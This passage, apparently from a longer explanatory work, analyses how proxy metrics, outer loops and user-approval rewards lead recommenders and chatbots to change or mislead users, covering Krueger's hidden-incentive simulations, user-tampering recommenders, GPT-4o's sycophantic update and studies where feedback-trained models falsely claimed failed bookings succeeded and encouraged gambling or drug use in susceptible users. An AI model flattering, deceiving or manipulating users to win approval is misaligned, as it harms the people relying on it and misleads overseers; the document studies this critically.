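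Even if the kinds of change being tested stay the same, a launch rule selects the changes with the highest proxy scores, whereas the proxy's average fit to the goal depends mostly on ordinary changes. This selection is dangerous when the gap between proxy and goal has a long tail, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved for gaps that are independent of the goal. If the gap follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the top proxy scores, higher scores go with worse outcomes. The largest proxy gains then come mostly from changes that exploit the proxy.

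In practice, the goal is seldom independent of the gap between it and the proxy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore drops that assumption. Dependence doesn't change the result when both the goal and the gap have thin tails. The paper also gives an example in which only the gap has a thick tail and too much optimization still does harm.

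A company can't easily tell which case it is in, because extreme results are rare in its archive. Bing's revenue-raising bug suggests that thick-tailed gaps occur. In practice, a company can protect itself by continuing to measure the long-term outcome directly for some launched changes, using holdouts or post-periods, and refitting the proxy when it diverges from that outcome.

### What a longer horizon rewards

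A two-week test captures little of a version's effect on users' habits, because users have hardly had time to change. Google measures this effect in a post-period, when both groups see the same page, so comparing them shows how the earlier treatment changed users. Once a company includes this measure in its OEC, it selects versions partly for their effect on users' habits.

For the mobile ads this was an improvement, because Google's short-term revenue metric had favoured too many ads and the longer view favoured fewer and better ones. But the measurement doesn't depend on why people click more. Suppose one team improves the pages behind the ads and another makes the "ad" label so faint that users gradually stop noticing it. If both raise clicks per ad by 5% in the post-period, they get the same score. Measuring long-term effects corrects the error of ignoring what users learn, but it also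 rewards changes that teach them the wrong thing. Researchers have studied this incentive in simulated recommenders.

Google's prediction model is safer in this respect than the direct measurement because it leaves out page design. A team can raise its score with more relevant ads or better landing pages, but not with a fainter ad label. Hohnhold and colleagues left design out because they couldn't predict its effects.

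The ad system's ranking formula scores the ads for one search at a time, without planning ahead. It accounts for long-term effects only through weights that people derived from months of experiments. Researchers have since proposed building those effects into the auction itself. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Yang Cai of Yale and three researchers at Google have modelled auctions that weigh users' future engagement against immediate revenue. Such an auction would give an ad credit for bringing a user back, whether the user returns because the ad was useful or because it was hard to ignore.

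## Simulated recommenders: when a second loop rewards changing the users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the algorithms behind social media feeds had already learned to change their users. He reasoned that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does better when it can predict what people will click on. Because people with extreme political views are easier to predict, he argued, the algorithm learns to make its users more extreme. He named the resurgence of fascism as one of the consequences. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage.

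zdgroff accepts that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubts that present ones do. People are hard to change, so any gain in predictability would be small compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. Another participant in the discussion, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation. Extreme political content gets clicks today, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows a lot of it, and some users become more extreme as a result.

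Both explanations predict more extreme users, but only Russell's requires the algorithm to get credit for changing them. A myopic bandit such as MSN's gets no such credit from its rewards, so if Russell is right about it, the credit must come from another source. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike looked for such a source in small simulations.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. They call the incentive revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

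Suppose that football fans on a news page are easier to predict than politics readers. Driving the politics readers away would then make predictions more accurate, which creates an incentive to do so. This incentive is hidden from a myopic bandit. Even if it is revealed to another learner, that learner might not pursue it, because it may be too hard to learn which stories drive politics readers away.

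Real systems are difficult to judge from the outside because a recommender that leaves its users alone may have no incentive to change them, or may have failed to learn how. Krueger and colleagues therefore designed tests so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it.

### Defecting now or cooperating for later

One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step it either cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on what it did the step before:

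| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward now but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −1/2 a step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Despite the names, the designers want the learner to defect. On the news page, cooperating would mean showing a story that few people click on today because it makes readers easier to predict tomorrow.

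Cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it increases the total discounted reward if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained learners with γ = 0 using REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. The learners almost always defected, as one would expect from the reply to Russell.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which engineers use to tune settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners side by side and compares them at regular intervals. Each time, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings. The reward stayed the same and every learner still had γ = 0, but in large populations the learners now often cooperated. Frequent comparisons strengthened the effect.

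To see why, take a learner that cooperates with probability p at every step. Its previous move was also cooperation with probability p, so its expected reward is

p · 1 − p · 1/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This rises with p, so the outer loop tends to copy the learners that cooperate most. Meanwhile, each learner's own updates push p down because they reflect only the immediate loss from cooperating. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

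Cooperation can survive even if the outer loop compares learners after every single step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that don't update themselves. All five cooperate until learner 1 switches to defecting. Applying the rules step by step gives these rewards:

| Step | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Other three | What the outer loop does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects, 1/2 | cooperates, 0 | 0 | Copies learner 1 over learner 2 |
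| 2 | defects, −1/2 | defects, 1/2 | 0 | Copies learner 2 over learner 1 |
| 3 | defects, −1/2 | defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 |
| 4 | cooperates, −1 | defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 1 again |
| 5 | cooperates, 0 | defects, −1/2 | 0 | Copies a cooperator over learner 2 |

Each defector collects the extra 1/2 only once, because its next move follows its own defection. Defection spreads to one other learner and then dies out.

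Other outer loops can have the same effect. Cooperation appeared again when Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE, which adjusted the learners to maximize their total reward over several steps. They also found the pattern in a prediction task where the learner had to guess two random numbers. Each number averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one removed the randomness from the other at the next step. Learners without an outer loop kept guessing close to zero, while large populations with one often made less accurate guesses to make the task easier later.

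### A myopic learner that cooperated without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also found an exception that occurs without a second loop. They gave the prisoner's dilemma to Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. With γ = 0, Q-learning amounts to the ε-greedy bandit without contexts, which keeps an average reward for each action. Here it explored with ε = 10%. In three of the five runs the paper shows in detail, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

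This happens because the learner's reward depends on its previous move, which it can't observe. If cooperation and defection preceded each action equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But an ε-greedy learner usually repeats its last action. While it is cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once defecting has the higher average, the learner switches to it, and each further defection earns −1/2. The average for defecting then falls until cooperating has the higher average again, and the learner switches back.

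In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. In the other runs, the average for defecting settled at about −0.45 and the average for cooperating at about −0.92, so the learner kept defecting.

This result is fragile. Only 10 of 30 runs ended in mostly cooperating, even though all 30 had a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues began each run as if the learner had just cooperated, and gave it one invented memory in which defecting had earned −1/2. Without such a start, the learner always ended up defecting, so there is little reason to expect ordinary bandits to end up cooperating. Still, the result shows that γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour if rewards depend on earlier actions that the learner can't observe. A news page can meet that condition, since yesterday's headlines may affect today's clicks without appearing in the context.

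### The simulated news page

To see whether these incentives matter for recommendation, Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news page with ten types of user and ten types of article. It repeats the following steps:

1. The simulation draws a user. Types that are more loyal to the page turn up more often.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which article the user will choose and puts one type of article in the top position.
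3. The user clicks on an article, with probabilities that depend on the user's interests.
4. The loyalty of that user type rises or falls in proportion to its interest in the top article. Its interest in that type of article also goes up slightly, whether or not the user clicked on it.

In the last step, the recommender's own choices change who visits and what they like, which is auto-induced distributional shift. The rise in interest represents the illusory truth effect, in which people are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before.

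Each trial had 20 recommenders, each with its own copy of the users. The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training, an outer loop that compared the recommenders' accuracy every ten steps, and 20 matching trials without it. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. A single type of user typically came to dominate the page's audience within a few hundred steps.

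A better recommender would change these users faster even without an incentive to do so, because it puts popular articles on top, which increases loyalty. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders of equal accuracy. Those with the outer loop had changed their users less than those without it when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can learn to respond to the incentive. That is plausible, but accuracy is an awkward basis for the comparison, because changing the users is one of the things that raises it.

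The experiment shows that if recommendations change users, adding an outer loop can increase that change even if the performance measure stays the same. It is not evidence that real recommenders change people. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the change into the environment, and the recommenders without an outer loop also changed their users.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. In the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that cooperates still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to the learner that arrives next. Cooperating no longer helps a learner outscore the others, so the outer loop stops selecting for cooperation.

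In both small tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of 10 compared after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

On the simulated news page, swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes in users under population-based training. Without the outer loop, swapping mainly made learning worse. This is probably because the copies of the page come to have different users. After a few hundred steps, one copy may have mostly football fans and another mostly politics readers, so a recommender trained on one does badly when it moves to the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, the rules and the best move are the same in every copy.

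### Long A/B tests as outer loops

The following example is an inference from Krueger and colleagues' results, since they didn't test A/B platforms. Suppose a publisher compares two myopic bandits, A and B, for three months, and each reader gets the same bandit on every visit. Because their settings differ, B shows more angry political stories than A. B's readers gradually develop a taste for these stories, and by the third month they click more than A's readers do, so the publisher ships B.

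Neither bandit got credit for changing its readers, but the test gave B credit for it. That makes the test an outer loop, as in population-based training. If the team then tests two variants of B, it selects for the same effect again.

A single test of this kind selects much more weakly than the outer loop in the simulations, which compared whole populations of learners many times. A platform that runs thousands of tests a year comes closer, though most of its tests change something other than a learning algorithm and last only a week or two. Microsoft's Auto-Optimize avoids rewarding changes to users by scoring settings on past visits.

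A publisher could imitate context swapping by reassigning readers to the two bandits each day, as Google did with one group of cookies in its ads experiments. Neither bandit would then keep the readers it had influenced. But daily reassignment hides long-term harm as well as long-term gains, so a publisher that relied on it alone would not notice if bandit B slowly drove readers away.

### Recommenders that count later rewards

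Even without an outer loop, a recommender can get credit for changing its users if its designers give it a longer horizon. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that recommenders have traditionally been myopic but that companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement. In the forum discussion, Flodorner points out that Facebook had experimented with such a method for its notifications.

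Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences drift towards whatever the recommender is likely to offer them. All the users start out with similar tastes. Elsewhere in the range of possible tastes there are two regions where people choose less randomly, so a recommender earns more engagement from users who move there. The researchers trained a myopic recommender and a long-horizon one, then scored the items users chose in three ways. One score uses the preferences users had at the time, another uses their original preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations:

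| Preferences used for the score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but it moved nearly all users' preferences to the same point, and the items they ended up choosing had roughly zero value by their original preferences. The myopic recommender moved preferences less far in the same direction, even though it had no incentive to change them.

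The last column shows a remedy. Carroll and colleagues added the other two scores to the recommender's objective, so it lost reward if it moved users far from where they started or from where they would have drifted anyway. Engagement fell by about 30%, and the other two scores rose well above those of the myopic recommender.

Nobody can observe preferences directly on a real platform, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the score of the harmful one, a long-horizon recommender trained inside the model without a penalty. It estimated a total score of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36. With the penalty, the estimate was close, at 15.15 against a true total of 15.52. If a team used such a model as a safety check, its estimates would be least accurate for the harmful recommender.

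The researchers chose the set-up so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they say that real settings may differ. The paper, which Russell co-wrote, is more cautious than his book, since it states that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, define this incentive more precisely. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. By this definition, a recommender that shows extreme content only because that content gets clicks today is not tampering, even if its users become more extreme.

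In their simulation, a Q-learning recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side later, up to a limit of 75%. The recommender learned a strategy with three phases:

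1. In roughly the first quarter, it tries left-wing and centrist articles, which shows what kind of user it has.
2. In the second quarter, it mostly shows right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicks on them.
3. In the second half, it mostly shows left-wing articles to a user who is now further to the left.

The middle phase pays off because it gains more clicks later than it loses at the time. Showing a left-wing user seven right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones loses about 2 clicks. If those articles raise the user's chance of clicking from 40% to 75%, the last 15 recommendations bring in about 5 more. The recommender showed left-wing articles to right-wing users in the same way, but didn't try to shift centrists because it couldn't polarize them.

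reallyeli suggested testing Russell's claim with this kind of choice, between an item that draws clicks now and one that draws fewer but polarizes users. The long-horizon learner chose to polarize, but gained little by it. A simple policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best source got about as much reward. However, that policy also showed some opposing articles by chance during its random phase, so part of its reward may have come from accidental polarization. As in the other simulations, Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect on users into the environment.

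### What feed ranking does to real users

Field experiments can test whether that effect exists outside simulations. Researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones during the 2020 US election, and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. If ranking had been making people more extreme, their views might have become somewhat more moderate after the change.

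Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest why there might be none. In 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 US users of X to its ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who had previously used the ranked feed didn't change their views when they lost it. But among the 1,206 who had previously used the chronological feed, those assigned to the ranked one used X more and moved towards conservative positions, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to have a negative view of Ukraine's president.

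The researchers trace part of this to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed promoted conservative content, and 11.7% of those who switched to it followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. People keep following these accounts after they leave the ranked feed, so switching it off doesn't undo the effect. This is auto-induced distributional shift on a real platform, because the accounts a user follows help determine what the feed can show later. The evidence on attitudes comes from people who had chosen the chronological feed, about a quarter of the sample, and they may respond differently from everyone else.

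The change also differs from the one Russell described. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. Users' opinions moved in one direction, and nothing in the results suggests that the users became easier to predict.

Other researchers have changed the ranking instead of switching it off. Piccardi and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a browser extension that intercepted each batch of posts on X and moved hostile partisan and antidemocratic posts up or down. According to Northeastern University, after ten days users who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about 2 points cooler.

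Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives, which favoured content such as constructive posts, posts that appeal to both parties, or reliable news. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about 1.5 points. This is small, but the gap has grown by only about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still got the normal ranking on their phones.

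The alternative feeds reduced active time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. If X's own ranking had polarized people because that held their attention best, a less polarizing feed should have reduced their time there. The comparison is limited because time on the site is only one of the things a platform may optimize, and users also reported slightly fewer positive experiences.

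Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that ranking can change political attitudes by a small amount, but they don't show that any platform's algorithm learned to cause such changes. A ranking that promotes whatever gets clicks today could have the same effects without estimating how users will behave later. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) supports this with a controlled experiment in which a personalized popularity ranking that rewarded engagement polarized its audience.

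Testing for the incentive would require changing how a recommender learns. A platform could train one version on immediate clicks and another on clicks over several months, then give both groups of users the same feed and compare the groups, as Google did in its post-period. If the long-horizon version changed users more, and did so by showing items that got fewer clicks at the time, that would support Russell's explanation over the simpler one. But Kasirzadeh and Evans note that experiments with actual users would raise ethical questions, since the researchers would be training a system that may learn to polarize those users.

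## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: thumbs-up data and A/B tests on a language model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default language model, and withdrew the update a few days later because the model had become too eager to please. Researchers call this fault sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, describes flattery as well as answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

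The recommenders in the earlier cases choose from posts and articles that people have written. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so rewarding it for user approval changes what it tells people.

### The update and the rollback

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. For each one, engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them:

1. They start from a model that has learned to predict text.
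2. They train it to imitate good answers by people or by existing models.
3. The model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. OpenAI checks the result with offline evaluations of skills such as maths and coding, safety tests, hands-on use by experts, and an A/B test on a small number of users.
5. People decide whether to release it.

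The reward signals in the third step cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and the freshness of its data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

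The offline evaluations of the combined model generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the model because of the positive signals from users.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It began returning users to the previous version on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

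Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously, for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the update down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then A/B tested those. Four unnamed employees said that one candidate, called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

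A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team thought HH felt off. Three unnamed employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's report says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem outside the formal tests, but the warning looks clearer in the employees' account than in OpenAI's.

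The rollback restored a version from late March called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included GG. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the gains in maths, science and coding. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, it could measure only the sycophancy that HH added. Over a series of such tests, a developer can approve a long drift in one direction without any single step looking large.

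### User approval as reward and as release test

User approval influenced the April update at two stages. During training, thumbs data was used to reward answers that users liked. Before release, the A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use.

A simple model shows why the second check adds less than it seems to. Suppose that approval of an answer is

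A = G + B + noise

where G is how much the answer helps the user and B is how much the user enjoys being agreed with. The A/B test uses different people from those whose feedback trained the model, so, like a repeated test, it removes the winner's curse. But B is much the same in both groups.

For example, suppose users ask about business plans that are all bad. When the model praises a plan, 60% of users approve, and when it points out the flaws, 40% do. The old model praises 30% of the plans, so its approval rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46%. After training on approval, the new model praises 70% of the plans. Its approval rate in the A/B test is 54%, 8 points higher, but the share of users who get honest advice has fallen from 70% to 30%.

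Two checks catch many more harmful updates if they fail for different reasons. If each check misses 20% of harmful updates, 4% pass both when the misses are independent, compared with 20% when both checks miss the same updates.

At OpenAI the overlap was only partial, since the thumbs reward was one of several and the A/B test also measured usage. At MSN, steady session numbers were a reason to believe the bandit hadn't gained clicks by misleading readers. But if the four employees are right, HH also did better on return visits. People return to a search engine mainly because it finds things, but they may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so return visits are a weaker safeguard for a chatbot.

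The offline evaluations didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't measure sycophancy either, which left the expert testers as the remaining check. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison praised the detail in OpenAI's report but thought the company's biggest mistake was giving the evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment (Willison, 2025).

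Willison was also surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs data for years, seemed to be using it as a reward for the first time. OpenAI had apparently used another kind of user approval for longer. A Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, which Low (2025) reprints in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method known inside OpenAI as "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. OpenAI also judged models by their "win rate" in similar comparisons.

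People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions with heavy training of this kind improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. The sources are unnamed, but if their claims are accurate, the reward and the release test measured nearly the same thing.

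### What OpenAI says about the cause

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes, including the thumbs reward, may each have contributed to sycophancy when combined. Together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company's first post emphasized feedback more, saying that the update had focused too much on short-term reactions.

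Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more definitely that OpenAI's teams found the cause to be training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They don't name a source for that finding.

The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe". If this unconfirmed claim is true, some of the flattery came from an instruction that engineers could delete in minutes, which would fit OpenAI's decision to change the prompt first.

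Later research also suggests that sycophancy has several causes. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured 13 publicly available models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, whereas every model with further training did. That further training includes both imitating good answers and learning from preferences, so the result doesn't show that learning from preferences is the cause. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that it is not the main cause. These studies concern sycophancy in general, and a thumbs reward could still have increased it in the April 2025 update.

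### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has published figures for a system that uses user approval both as a training reward and as a release test. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured approval by the "Love" reaction, a heart emoji that people can attach to answers from Meta's chatbot. Only about one answer in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a small language model on a million examples to predict the chance of a Love reaction, then used its predictions as a reward for a larger model, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

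Han and colleagues also propose using the predictor to block releases. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live A/B tests. None of those versions had been directly optimized for Love reactions, so the correlation is weak evidence of how reliable the score would be for a model that had been. They recommend combining the predictor with other checks because it mostly measures positive tone.

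They then ran an A/B test of three versions that differed in the weight on the Love reward, with at least a million prompts each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love reward | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Love reactions per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's gain is well established. The moderate version's gain is 9.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues say their method maintains helpfulness, which is a fair description of the moderate version but not of the aggressive one.

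The goodbyes are an example of causal Goodhart. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as others to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over, and it answered a user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

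Han and colleagues had chosen the Love reaction partly because it correlated with retention. New users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point larger share of their answers had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Like the viewing-hours figure in the streaming example, this compares different users, so a model that earns more hearts may not keep more users. Han and colleagues suspect that the goodbyes trade long-term engagement for short-term approval.

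### Training on simulated users

Five months before the ChatGPT update, two of the researchers who had simulated recommenders in 2022 took part in a similar study of language models. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on nothing but the approval of simulated users. Their main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to be safe. Each round of training had four steps:

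1. The model answers users whose situations another language model has written, such as a man who wants to quit smoking but fears losing his edge at work.
2. A language model plays each user and rates the conversation from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. A training method called KTO, which needs only such separate ratings and not pairs of answers, makes the first kind of answer more likely and the second kind less likely.

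The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising, then evaluated the copy with the highest ratings, since a developer would probably choose that one. They therefore used the ratings both to train the model and to choose which copy to evaluate.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, a chatbot therapist learned to encourage habits such as gambling or drug use, because users who asked about these habits gave it good ratings when it did.

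Few real users would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Only 2% of users were "gameable", meaning they rated harmful encouragement highly. The others preferred sound advice. The trained model gave harmful encouragement to the 2% and continued to give the rest appropriate advice.

The notes on gameable users originally described them as gullible or dependent on the therapist, which might have made them unusually easy to pick out. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When the notes and opening messages were identical, the model had to use the conversation itself to tell users apart and made more mistakes, behaving harmfully towards 75% of gameable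 users and 20% of the others.

An A/B test of approval would probably miss harmful encouragement. If it raises the ratings of 2% of users from 3 to 9 and everyone else's stay the same, the average rises by 0.12 points. Splitting the results by type of user wouldn't help, because approval doesn't fall in any group.

The therapy conversations lasted a single exchange, so this learner was myopic, but it still learned to tell each user whatever earned immediate approval. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps. Harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, which they attribute to unstable training.

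The safeguards they tried were only partly effective. In the therapy setting, mixing in standard safety data made little difference to the harm, even when safety data was 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had often failed to detect the harmful models. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking.

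The main limitation is that the researchers decided what the simulated users would reward. As in the recommender simulations, the experiment shows what training does if such users exist. The 2% is an assumption, not an estimate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. They did not test real users because of the cost and ethical problems. OpenAI also combined the thumbs data with other rewards, which should make such extreme results less likely.

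### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, announce even subtle updates, and in some cases let volunteers try a model first. The most important change is the power to block a launch on qualitative evidence, because expert judgement doesn't share the bias of user approval. Whether it works depends on how often OpenAI uses it, which outsiders can't see.

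In its first post, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This would help if people tire of flattery, as Google's users learned to ignore poor ads, but it would do harm if flattery makes some people more attached to the chatbot.

OpenAI's next main model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025 and was less sycophantic on the available measures. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the standard GPT-5 model and 4 for its reasoning version, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to preliminary figures on Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*.

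OpenAI also worked on how its models respond to users in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards in these conversations. Sycophancy persists in chatbots generally. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study of personal advice in which AI systems approved of users' actions more often than humans did, even when the actions were unsafe or unethical.

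Some users preferred the old behaviour and complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When the company announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimates at about 100,000 people.

The pressure to increase usage continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four unnamed employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. According to the Journal report that Low reprints, Altman asked staff in December to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that such signals had given daily usage a "wow" bump, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure. A spokeswoman said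 the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

Daily use is a doubtful measure of how much a chatbot helps people. OpenAI and MIT had followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since lonely people may use it more. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* also reports that, according to three employees, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. A proposal to suggest breaks during very long sessions was shelved for several months.

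### How the loop differs from a bandit

MSN's bandit picks one of about 20 articles, but ChatGPT's action is a whole text. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word sequences, so no editor can approve them all in advance. Inverse propensity scoring on whole answers is also impractical, because a different model will almost never exactly reproduce a long answer from the log. Meta instead trained a predictor to score answers that no user had seen, and the larger model could then exploit the predictor's mistakes.

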